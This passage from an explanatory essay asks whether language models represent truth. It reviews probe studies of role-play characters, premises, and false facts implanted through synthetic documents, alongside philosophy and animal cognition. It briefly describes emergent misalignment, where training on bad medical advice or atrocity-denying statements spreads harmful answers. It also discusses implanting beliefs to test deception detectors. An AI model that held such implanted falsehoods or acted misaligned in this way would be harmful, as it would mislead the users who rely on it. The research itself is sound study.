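The gap can be positive even when both kinds of falsehood score as less true than before. At layer 30 of Llama, a prompt describing the character lowered the uncalibrated scores of believed falsehoods by 0.91 and those of rejected ones by 1.88, so the gap is −0.91 + 1.88 = 0.97.

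These scores are unreliable at layer 30, because a probe fitted to plain text did no better than chance there on statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe's AUROC on such statements was 0.92, the gap was still positive for all 15 characters. The gap averaged 0.86 with a prompt alone and 0.93 after training the model to play the character.

The gap suggests that the character's beliefs have some influence on the scores, but part of it may come from the historical setting. In one experiment, the prompt included 32 facts about the character's life, written in the first person. At layer 30 of Llama, these facts produced a gap of 0.88. Facts about the other characters' lives produced a gap of 0.67, and encyclopedia facts 0.33, so most of the effect didn't depend on whose life the facts described. In Qwen, however, only facts about the character's own life produced a positive gap.

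### Three kinds of training

Sturgeon and colleagues also compared three ways of changing a model by training. In role-play training, the model learns from 300 questions answered in character. Character training teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on descriptions of itself in character. The third method trains the model on a narrow set of harmful examples, in this case bad medical advice, and the model begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects as well. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

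The researchers adapted belief tests for implanted facts to see how firmly the models held to their claims. They put a false claim in the model's turn and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Reported shift in truth score | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
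|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts in Qwen came in the same order, at 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15.

Role-play training changed Llama's answers far more than it changed the truth scores. The trained model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but the scores for the character's mistaken beliefs moved only a twentieth of the way from false to true. They ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths the character would have accepted. When challenged on a mistaken belief, the model usually retracted it, often while staying in character. It defended true statements from the character's era 64.9 percent of the time, so it did not retract every claim that was challenged.

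The other two shifts are not directly comparable with this one. Sturgeon and colleagues describe 0.124 as a shift in one passage and as a gap at layer 30 in another. At layer 56, the gap after character training was 0.201, while role-play training produced no such gap on the same scale. The 0.28 figure comes from different statements, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Calling Hitler a visionary leader is partly a value judgment, so a higher score might reflect approval as well as belief.

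The 56 percent rate is also an average over 13 subjects, including ordinary facts whose truth scores hardly changed. The model often defended false claims on every subject. This looks like general stubbornness, though that doesn't explain why the model defended only 35 percent of true statements.

Character training provides the best evidence that a model can take on a character's worldview. It raised the probe scores of the character's false beliefs relative to other falsehoods, and lowered the scores of modern truths that the character's era rejected relative to truths that the era accepted. The trained model also denied modern truths more often than the original Llama did, by 37.5 percentage points. However, the lowering of modern truths appeared only when the researchers fitted a new probe to the trained model, and not with the original probe, perhaps because training had rotated the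 truth direction.

### Why the results differ

The two studies used different models, but model size probably doesn't explain the difference in their results. Among the Gemma models, the reversals were clearest at 27 billion parameters, weaker at 12 billion and hardly present at 4 billion. If that trend held across companies, Llama 3.3 70B should have shown larger changes than Gemma, but it showed smaller ones. The models may still differ in post-training, so the best check would be to run both tests on the same model.

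The subject matter is a more plausible explanation. Gemma answered general science questions almost perfectly before any conversation, but it was less reliable about chakras and consciousness, so those answers may have been easier to change. The conversations also argued for the claims that the researchers tested, whereas a prompt that describes Darwin's life and manner of speaking need not mention the aether. Gemma's scores for general facts, which the conversations had not discussed, also kept their order, so the two studies agree on this point.

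The tokens at which the studies read activations may also matter. "Yes" is true or false only as an answer to a question, and the activation there may largely reflect whether it is a suitable reply. Sturgeon and colleagues read activations at the end of a complete statement that did not answer a question. They also fitted their probe to plain statements, whereas Lampinen and colleagues fitted theirs to answers, so the two probes may have found different directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* makes this more plausible, because merely asking a model to judge correctness greatly changed the direction that the paper's probes found.

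On the speaker reading, having the model play Darwin should have little effect when a statement is in the user's turn, because the statement is still the user's claim. It should have a larger effect when Darwin makes the claim himself. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they scored the statements in the model's own turn. The shared-prompt test with fact-denying characters is also evidence against the speaker reading, since the new probe that von Klinski and colleagues fitted still separated true replies from false ones in the character's turn.

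The studies also used different measures. Lampinen and colleagues compared the correct and wrong answers to the same question. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly compared falsehoods with other falsehoods or with the same falsehoods' earlier scores. These comparisons can show that a claim about the aether has become more acceptable, but not that it now scores higher than its denial. Scoring each of Darwin's beliefs together with its negation would make the results easier to compare.

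Finally, a conversation might rotate the truth direction, so that a probe fitted beforehand no longer reads it correctly. *How Context Shapes Truth* measured the angle between truth directions with and without accompanying text in four models. The directions were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and most closely aligned in the middle ones. The angle was larger when the text contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed. If a direction rotates by an angle θ without changing in length, the difference between true and false scores along the old direction is multiplied by cos θ. The difference halves at 60 degrees, disappears at 90 and reverses only beyond that. A rotation large enough to reverse it would also have reversed the scores on the general questions in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, unless it affected only the topic under discussion.

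### What a premise does to a truth score

A truth score can change with context even when the model isn't playing a character. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models school science questions. Each came with relevant facts as premises, followed by a proposed answer. For example, one question is when New York has its shortest days, and one premise is that December is in New York's winter. The prompt labels the premise correct or incorrect. The table gives average truth scores for Llama-2-7B, from a probe fitted without premises.

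| Proposed answer | Premises called correct | Premises called incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the premises ("December") | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Contradicts the premises ("June") | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Without premises, the average score across correct and wrong answers was 0.50. The rise from 0.50 to 0.78 cannot be attributed entirely to the premises, because the answers that follow from them are also the correct ones. Comparing the columns avoids this problem. Calling the premises incorrect lowered the score of correct answers by 0.19 and raised the score of wrong answers by 0.17.

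This kind of sensitivity is not necessarily a fault. Schouten and colleagues distinguish three kinds of belief that a truth score might reflect. A prior belief ignores the context, while a conditional belief takes the context to be true. A marginal belief depends on the model's own judgment of the premise, so it stays the same whether the prompt calls the premise correct or incorrect. A person can easily keep these separate, for example by working out what would follow if December were a summer month in New York without coming to believe that it is.

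The scores in the table change with the label on the premise, so they don't reflect only prior or marginal beliefs. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the label mattered more in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that this kind of post-training makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own judgment. That could help explain why Gemma's scores changed so much after conversations in which it had apparently made the claims itself.

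Irrelevant premises also moved the same probe's scores on Llama-2-7B about as far as relevant ones did, whether they were random letters or real sentences with no bearing on the answer. Fitting the probe with premises present reduced these effects to a little over half the effect of relevant premises. Someone with the concept of truth would not change her mind about New York's winters after reading a line of random letters, so these probes do badly on the error standard. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones may handle irrelevant text better.

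Another experiment used descriptions of a picture the model could not see, so only the premise could support or contradict a statement. The premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet", but calling the premise incorrect should remove that support. For statements supported by their premise, the average score was 0.67 when the premise was called correct and 0.71 when it was called incorrect. The probe seems to have responded to the connection between the two sentences and not to whether the premise was called correct, much as the early probes did not respond to "not".

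Schouten and colleagues also altered the activations of premises in Llama-2-13B. Moving a premise toward the false end of the direction lowered the scores of statements that followed from it, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the scores of statements that contradicted it. The direction therefore seems to play a part in how the model draws conclusions. This is partial evidence for the use standard, because they measured the effect on another truth score, not on what the model wrote.

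### Testing the three readings

No single reading explains all of these results. The factual reading fits Llama's small shifts after role-play training but not Gemma's reversals. The speaker reading fits the reversals, but it predicts that a model playing Darwin should represent his false beliefs as true almost as strongly as it does ordinary truths. The expected-answer reading fits the original opposite-day result but needs the extra assumption about separate coordinates to explain the corrected direction. All three could be right about different directions, because a model's activations can represent the facts, the character's beliefs and the expected answer at once.

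Researchers could separate them by combining a character with a game, as in the last row of the table about the Sun. They would fit a probe to ordinary questions, have the model play a medieval astronomer, and then have the astronomer agree to give wrong answers. If the probe follows the facts, "No" should score higher throughout. If it follows what the speaker believes, "Yes" should score higher once the astronomer appears, including during the game. If it follows the expected answer, "Yes" should score higher for the astronomer until the game begins, when "No" should score higher again. Researchers must keep the game out of the fitting data, and they should check beforehand that the model can answer the question correctly and play both parts.

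The same experiment could test whether a model represents the facts and the astronomer's beliefs separately, as someone with the concept of truth can. Sturgeon and colleagues found a possible sign of this. A linear probe was 95.2 percent accurate at distinguishing falsehoods that a character would have believed from those he would have rejected. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. But a language model had written the two sets of statements from different instructions, so the probe may have detected a difference in style or content instead of the character's beliefs.

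## Models trained to believe false facts

A model that plays Darwin keeps its ordinary information about light waves, so it is hard to tell what it believes while it plays him. Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by training a model to hold a false belief. This also separates what the model takes to be true from what the experimenter labeled true, which mostly coincide in ordinary test data. Suppose researchers train a model until it takes 450 °F, instead of 350 °F, to be the usual temperature for baking cakes. A state that represents what the model takes to be true should now mark 450 as true and 350 as false, while a state that only matches the experimenter's labels should still mark 350 as true.

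In animal research, the closest practice to training a model on false facts is raising a subject with a known learning history. Oden and colleagues, for example, knew that their infant chimpanzees had trained on only two items. Although nobody knows everything a language model was trained on, researchers know where it learned a falsehood they invented.

Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450 °F separates what the model takes to be true from what is true and from what most people believe. But it also makes "450" more probable in sentences about cakes and strengthens the association between that number and cakes. A probe that tracked probability or association would therefore change along with the belief, so this method alone cannot distinguish it from a probe that tracks what the model takes to be true.

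### Training on synthetic documents

The best method so far is to train the model on invented documents that treat the false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background and the claim's consequences. If the claim were that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, the description would have to cover whether a year is still the same length. A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, proposes ideas for each type, writes the documents, and criticizes and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents for each claim, averaging about 500 tokens each.

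The researchers then train the model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict these documents token by token, as in its original training. They mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each invented document. Without these precautions, the model brings up the claim where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on false claims about an ALS drug might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in health policy.

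Variety in the documents matters, as it did for the pigeons that learned from larger sets of pictures. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at applying the claim elsewhere.

Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 false claims by plausibility and tested them one at a time. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its original training text ends.

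| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022. |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days. |

For comparison, the researchers also tried two simpler methods. In the first, they stated the claim in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts written by Claude. In the second, they directly edited a small part of the model's weights so that a phrase about baking cakes led to "450" instead of "350".

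### Acting on the claim and defending it

A model could learn to repeat a false claim about ovens without taking it to be true. Slocum and colleagues therefore gave their model tasks that depended on the claim but did not mention it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers dropped ambiguous responses.

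Document training and prompting both usually led the model to act on the false claim, though less reliably when the claim was egregious. Editing the weights mostly failed. Document training also worked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though all the invented documents were in English. A separate replication, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, used 10,000 documents stating that honey spoils quickly. It got broadly similar results with the same Llama model, which had almost never endorsed the claim before training.

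The same post argues that the tests do not measure belief, because a model can pass them when a false claim is put in its prompt, and prompting does not make a model believe the claim in any sense that matters.

The two methods differ more clearly when the model is challenged. In one test, the researchers showed models a passage stating that the Kansas amendment had passed, told them that a model with false beliefs had written it, and asked what was false. The prompted model answered correctly that 59 percent of voters had rejected the amendment. The model trained on documents quibbled about the timing of a six-week ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. Models trained on documents also kept most of their claims through a four-turn debate with Claude, while prompted models often abandoned theirs. Telling the trained models that they had just learned something false and should answer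 from first principles made only a slight difference.

Training instilled egregious claims less firmly. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. On most of the tests, the probability that the model gave to the false multiple-choice answer before this training accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between claims. Implausible claims also required more distinct documents. One egregious claim, about a supposedly widespread programming practice, appeared in 80 percent of answers to open questions after training on 40,000 different documents, but in only 50 percent after training on 2,000 documents repeated for the same number of steps.

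The researchers tested whether longer reasoning would help the trained models notice the problem. They used Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, with two claims from each category except events after the cutoff. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect, and the model changed sides while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. Slocum and colleagues point out that such models may have had no training in questioning their own beliefs.

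Pretending also doesn't explain the results well. A model told to pretend a claim was true scored highly on ordinary questions, but much lower when a wrong answer would cause real harm. In that situation, models trained on documents continued to treat subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff as true far more often than the pretending model did.

The trained models abandoned the implanted claim much more often when a simulated web search returned the true account. For most kinds of claim, a search that returned the false account misled the original Llama about as often as the true account corrected the trained models. In this respect, an implanted belief behaves much like one the model acquired in ordinary training.

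### What truth probes detect after training

Slocum and colleagues fitted a linear probe to 200 statements that assigned things to categories, such as whether a certain name belonged to a company or a plant. They applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims and counted a success only if the probe scored both the implanted answer as true and the correct answer as false. After document training, this happened at a high rate for all but the most egregious claims. The probe's scores matched what the researchers had taught the model rather than the facts, even though the probe had been fitted to correct labels on other subjects.

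We would expect this of a probe that detects what a model takes to be true. But the probe also followed claims in the prompt, including ones that the model would drop under pressure. Because it read the activation at the end of the model's answer, it may have detected only the expected answer. Another result slightly supports the view that it detects what the model takes to be true. When the researchers warned the models that they had learned something false, the probe's scores shifted more for prompted claims than for claims learned from documents, in line with the models' behavior.

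In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues checked whether *any* single direction could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They taught 20 false claims and 20 true ones to Llama 3.1 8B by the same method, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained it. They fitted a probe to 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Including the implanted truths prevented the probe from succeeding merely by detecting that the model had learned something from invented documents.

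The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the ones about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The misses about later events are not surprising, because the model's original training gave it no contrary information for a probe to find. The three misses about earlier events are more surprising, since the original training text did contradict those claims.

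The model did not necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods that the probe detected, because part of the probe's direction responded to whether something was normal or surprising, and the invented documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. Training on a narrow subject also leaves other traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined five claims taught this way. Using fewer documents or adding unrelated text weakened the traces, but also affected how far the models accepted the claims.

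Training might also damage the representation of truth instead of changing what it contains. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that after small Llama models learned egregious falsehoods, a linear probe was generally worse at separating true statements from false ones. If so, a probe's mistake about an implanted claim could partly reflect a weaker signal. Reversed scores are therefore better evidence than uncertain ones, and researchers should check that the probe still works on unrelated statements. Slocum and colleagues checked their standard probe on other simple true and false statements, and it generalized well.

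### Putting the false fact in the prompt

Document training needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on nearly 500,000 documents about 1,025 claims, putting the relevant claim in the slot before each document. They then put claims in the slot that had not appeared in training. Given the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model "remembered" this while reasoning and calculated that Apple would be 28 years old in 2023.

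They defined the belief rate as the share of responses that acted on the claim without mentioning the slot or the prompt. On simple questions about new claims, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for acting on the claim without citing its source. On questions about consequences and on numerical estimates, both versions came close to models trained on documents about the particular claim, except for events after the cutoff.

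A model can easily pass some of these questions without believing the claim. One asked how many years separated the founding of Facebook and the creation of Python "based on this account", which a model could answer just by understanding the account. Results also varied between models. About 90 percent of responses from the larger Qwen3.6 27B followed the claim, but at most 20 percent did so without citing the prompt.

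The prompted beliefs were weaker under pressure. Sutradhar and Roger had a user object twice, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative references. On one set of 80 claims, the original model still held the false claim in 0.6 percent of conversations, the trained model in 47 percent, and the rewarded version in 55 percent. Models trained on documents about a single claim did better in this kind of test and on questions that presupposed the true account. On those questions, the reward made the prompted model slightly worse.

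Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the claim as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which finds the words that an activation in the middle of the model would make more likely in the output. At the end of the slot, they counted how many of the top ten words were like "false" or "mistaken". For the original model, the average was 0.534 after false claims and 0.007 after true ones. For the trained model, it was 0.013 after false claims and 0.010 after true ones.

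This suggests that training removed the model's objection to the claim, but training also suppressed the signal more widely. When the researchers put false statements in the prompt outside the slot, the count was 1.74 in the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. The rewarded version was the only trained model in which the count predicted which claims the model would defend. It was less likely to defend claims with a higher count against the two objections.

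Sutradhar and Roger also found a side effect of the older method. They asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The average probability of answering "real" was 0.008 for the original model, 0.116 for the prompt-based model, and 0.343 for models trained on documents about a single false claim. Confidence in real things hardly changed. Teaching a model one falsehood in this way therefore seems to make it more likely to accept others.

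### Does checking the implant assume what it should prove?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a circularity in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They wanted to test lie detectors on models that knowingly say false things, and had hoped to create such models by implanting a known belief. But checking that the implant worked requires the same methods as finding out what a model without an implanted belief believes. The problem is just as serious for truth probes, because we would like to validate them using implanted beliefs, but Slocum and colleagues use probes to check whether the implants worked.

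An implanted belief could depend on context, which would make it harder to check for. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When other prompts cast Gemini as characters such as a secret service agent hiding a security breach, inviting it to stop role-playing nearly always led it to identify itself as Gemini again. They infer that some prompts change what a model believes, while others only get it to role-play.

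We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. A language model's beliefs are harder to infer because we are also unsure of its goals. In plain conversation, we also can't compare its words with its actions, because all it does is produce words.

Agreement among independent tests answers part of the objection. Nobody could check the first thermometers against a known temperature, but agreement among thermometers that work on different principles is still evidence that they are accurate. Tests of belief can provide similar evidence if they can fail for different reasons and if they disagree when the belief is absent. The tests that Slocum and colleagues used meet these conditions to some extent. When a claim was given in the prompt, models passed the tests on related tasks and the standard probe but failed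 when challenged. Models that were pretending to believe a claim passed on ordinary questions but failed when a wrong answer would do harm. When models had learned plausible claims from documents, most of the tests agreed. A tendency to defend a claim might explain why a model wins a debate about ovens, but not why it writes 450 °F into the oven's code.

The tests are not fully independent, however. Language models wrote the documents and judged the answers, so a shared bias could affect several tests at once. Agreement among the tests is also weaker evidence once training rewards a model for passing one of them, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge about their final stage. The best additional evidence would be consequential decisions by the model that researchers had predicted and had not used to develop the method.

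When the tests disagree, as with the false law of gravity, the model may have no single belief about the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* suggests that models have collections of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. On that view, a researcher should report which tendencies the training produced rather than try to decide whether the model "really" believes the claim.

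Even when these tests agree, the belief might belong only to the assistant character, because nearly all of them address the model as an ordinary assistant. Slocum and colleagues found that training can tie a claim to a role. When they trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a claim was true, it did not act on the claim once they removed the instruction. Testing a successfully implanted belief in many other roles, and in plain text with no assistant, would show how far it extends.

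### Why this is evidence about belief

For plausible claims, document training meets the transfer standard well in behavior, since the claims carried over from English articles to code, estimates and other languages. It meets the control standard only in part. The standard probe's reversal is hard to explain if the probe follows the facts or common opinion, but the documents also changed which words the model associates with each other, which it may be following instead. A better control would be to implant a claim while keeping those associations fixed, for instance with documents that mention 350 °F and 450 °F equally often in connection with cakes but consistently treat one as a mistake.

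The use standard is also half met. The implanted claim guides what the model does, but neither study shifted activations along the truth direction to see whether the model would return to 350 °F. Until someone runs this test, the behavior and the probe's scores could have separate causes. The fairness standard is easier to meet here than in most experiments, because researchers can confirm that a model learned a claim before they interpret a probe's score for it.

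Even if all of this succeeded, it would mainly be evidence that the model has a belief-like representation. A model that has learned to set ovens to 450 °F may have a false belief about ovens, as the dog on the pond had about the ice, without having a concept of truth. The standard probe adds a little more evidence. It was fitted to other subjects and still classified the implanted claims as true, which suggests that the model marks the claims it accepts in a similar way across subjects.

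Models can come to believe claims even when their training documents warn that the claims are false, which gives some reason to doubt that they apply a concept of truth while they learn. Slocum and colleagues began every invented document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When the researchers asked directly, the models easily recognized that the documents were untrustworthy. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report, describes a study by Mayne and colleagues in which models trained on documents that labeled their own claims as entirely false still showed belief in those claims 88.6 percent of the time on average.

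A person with the concept of truth can remember a claim labeled false without believing it. These models can apparently do this when the document is in their context, but not reliably when they are trained on it. This counts against the error standard, although people also sometimes come to believe things they first heard as rumors. The failure may come from how training changes the weights rather than from what the models can represent, so a useful study would give people and models the same labeled falsehoods to read, then test both later without the text.

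## Evidence about understanding truth as such

A system could sort every true statement from every false one, and act on the result, without understanding that a statement can be true when nobody believes it. The person on the bank of the frozen pond understands this, and she can apply it to her own beliefs as well as to the village's. Most experiments on truth probes don't test for this understanding, because they measure how well a model's internal state separates true statements from false ones.

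### Surprise at an empty pocket

Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, argued that nothing can have beliefs without understanding truth as such. In his example, a dog chasing a cat doesn't see it swerve into a maple at the last second, and barks up an oak instead. We would naturally say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree nearby, but Davidson finds it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog therefore believes the cat is in the oldest tree, because a belief about a tree needs many other beliefs around it, such as that trees grow and that they burn. He grants that we predict the dog's behavior well by talking about its beliefs, but notes that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might predict a missile's behavior equally well by supposing that it wanted to destroy an airplane.

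His main argument has two steps: having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and having that concept requires language. For the first step, he imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding none. He could stop believing in the coin, or be startled, without thinking about his earlier belief. To be *surprised*, he has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, which means judging that the earlier belief was false. Since a belief is a state that can be true or false, he concludes that anyone with the concept of belief also has the concept of objective truth. He also thinks that any creature with a general stock of beliefs must be capable of such surprise.

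The second step of Davidson's argument is weaker. He argues that communication is enough to show that someone has the concept of truth, because two people can disagree only if they consider the same claim and share that concept. But he also needs to show that there is no other way to acquire the concept, and he admits he doesn't know how. He offers an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but needs a second vantage point to tell its distance. Language gives two creatures that interact with the same object something like that second vantage point.

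Davidson also denies that discriminating, learning, or generalizing to new stimuli shows any grasp of the difference between what is believed and what is true. On his view, even a perfect score on every transfer test would not show that a pigeon or a model has the concept of truth.

Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that the evidence contradicts some step of Davidson's argument whichever of several meanings he gives "the concept of belief". On a demanding reading, having the concept means being able to pass a false-belief test, for example by predicting that someone who was out of the room when a toy was moved will look for it in its old place. On the usual account, children pass at about four, but children of two and three already tell us what they think and want, so they have beliefs before they have this concept. Some experiments suggest that infants pass suitable versions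 of the test before they can talk. If so, Davidson is wrong that the concept requires language.

On a weaker reading, which Roskies thinks is closer to what Davidson meant, having the concept requires only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson treats surprise as a sign of this understanding, and there is good evidence that creatures without language show something like surprise. In 1992, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected outcomes. Roskies suggests that an infant who trusts what she sees over what she expected distinguishes belief from reality.

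This is a strong reply to the claim about language, for which Davidson had no proof. It is less clear that the infants were surprised in his sense. An infant could compare the scene with her expectation and look longer without judging that the expectation was false. Similarly, when a language model is trained, the training program constantly measures how improbable the model rated the actual next token and adjusts the weights accordingly. That is a response to a failed prediction, but it gives us no reason to think the model has a concept of truth. Better evidence would be a creature treating something as having been *wrong* and drawing further conclusions from that.

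### Monkeys that ignore an unreliable caller

The closest evidence of this kind from animals is probably an experiment that Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth published in 1988 and summarized in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (1996). Female vervet monkeys often give a long, loud trill, the "wrr", when they see a neighboring group encroaching on their range. If the encounter turns aggressive, they often give a "chutter", which sounds quite different. Vervets also have separate alarm calls for leopards and eagles. Listeners climb trees when they hear the leopard call, and look up or run into bushes when they hear the eagle call.

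The researchers repeatedly played a monkey the recorded call of one member of her group when there was nothing to call about, until she stopped responding. Then they played a different call. Allen, who helped plan the experiment, adds in *Information and uncertainty in meerkats and monkeys* (2013) that the researchers hid the loudspeakers and played a call only when the real caller was out of sight. Suitable moments were so rare that the repetitions took days or weeks.

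| Call played repeatedly | Test call | Response to the test call |
|---|---|---|
| One monkey's wrr | The same monkey's chutter | Still weak |
| One monkey's wrr | Another monkey's chutter | Normal |
| One monkey's leopard alarm | The same monkey's eagle alarm | Strong |

These comparisons suggest that the listeners had learned that a particular monkey's calls about neighbors were unreliable. They had not just grown used to a sound, because wrrs and chutters sound different, or to a voice, because they still reacted to the eagle alarm from the monkey whose leopard alarms they ignored.

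A killjoy explanation, which Allen discusses, is still possible. Wrrs and chutters occur in similar situations, so a monkey could have learned to associate them, and losing interest in one would then reduce her interest in the other. Cheney and Seyfarth think that monkeys compare calls by meaning and that listeners respond to what has usually followed a call. But they think monkeys probably do not attribute mental states to each other, and they don't claim that the listener thinks the caller is mistaken or lying.

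The results for alarm calls also suggest that the monkeys don't apply a general notion of falsehood. If you caught someone repeatedly raising false alarms about leopards, you would probably begin to doubt her about eagles too, but the vervets didn't. This is only weak evidence that they lack such a notion, because ignoring a real eagle could be fatal, while looking up takes almost no effort. A meerkat version of the experiment found no transfer at all, which is also hard to interpret. In a later experiment, meerkats became more vigilant when they heard the same animal call from opposite sides about four seconds apart, so they can evidently recognize callers when it matters to them.

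A better test would give the listener a reason to change her mind about the earlier calls. Suppose she ignores a caller and then finds clear signs that the neighbors had been there all along. If she had judged the calls false, she should now trust the caller's chutters as well as its wrrs again. If she had merely stopped responding, the signs should make little difference.

### Do models separate what is believed from what is true?

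We can ask a language model about belief and truth directly. Suzgun and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a set of questions called KaBLE for this purpose. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. They found that models denied the belief more often when X was false. The 2025 journal version is titled *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact*.

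*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) suggests a different explanation. It tested ten open models, including Qwen 3.5 from 2026, on the same 1,000 statements, half of them false, using "believe" and 17 other expressions in its place. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true statements than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false statements.

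The reversal makes sense if the models were checking the facts instead of answering the question. Someone who doubts a false statement is right to doubt it, so a model that judges whether the attitude is justified will answer yes. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. When it included a check of the statement, the models were right about the user's attitude to false statements 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when it didn't. Nguyen and Salim then added instructions about fact-checking. The table gives the models' average accuracy on false statements.

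| The user's expression | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding one sentence of instruction removed more than half of the errors for the first group of expressions. By the fairness standard, most of the original failure therefore doesn't count against the models' ability to distinguish belief from truth, because they had misread the question as one about the facts. The remaining errors are harder to explain this way. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading companies' closed models, which may behave differently.

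But success on this task isn't good evidence of a concept of truth either. The correct answer is always yes, so a model can succeed by noticing that the question repeats the user's first sentence. Nguyen and Salim suggest adding questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would make this harder. The most informative questions would require the model to draw one conclusion from a belief and a different one from a fact that conflicts with it.

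### Does competence with language settle it?

Some philosophers think we already have enough evidence to attribute a concept of truth to AI systems. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, respond to the common charge that ChatGPT has no concept of truth and is therefore a "bullshitter", someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Several leading theories of language, including Davidson's, make truth essential to linguistic competence, and critics conclude that ChatGPT lacks competence because it lacks the concept. Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT plainly understands and answers questions, so if competence requires the concept of truth, ChatGPT has it.

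The argument is valid, but it will persuade only people who already accept that ChatGPT is competent in the sense those theories require. If competence means producing and responding to sentences appropriately, ChatGPT is competent, but it is doubtful that this kind of competence requires a concept of truth. If competence means communicating in Davidson's sense, with a grasp of a shared world, then whether ChatGPT is competent is part of what we want to know.

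For readers who aren't convinced, Cappelen and Dever add that having a concept of truth may require little. Deflationists, whose view they describe as the leading one among specialists, think that truth has no hidden nature to explain. On this view, having the concept means using "true" correctly in a few contexts, which ChatGPT does easily. For example, it recognizes that "snow is white" is true just in case snow is white.

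Cappelen and Dever also argue that ChatGPT *aims* at truth, because its training text comes from millions of people who were mostly trying to say true things. In their analogy, training kept the weights that did well on that text, somewhat as evolution keeps the traits that help an animal survive. One problem with the analogy is that the initial training rewards a model equally for predicting a true sentence and a false one. Even if the argument succeeds, having an aim is different from having a concept. Their own example of an evolved aim is the heart, which has the aim of circulating blood without any concept of blood.

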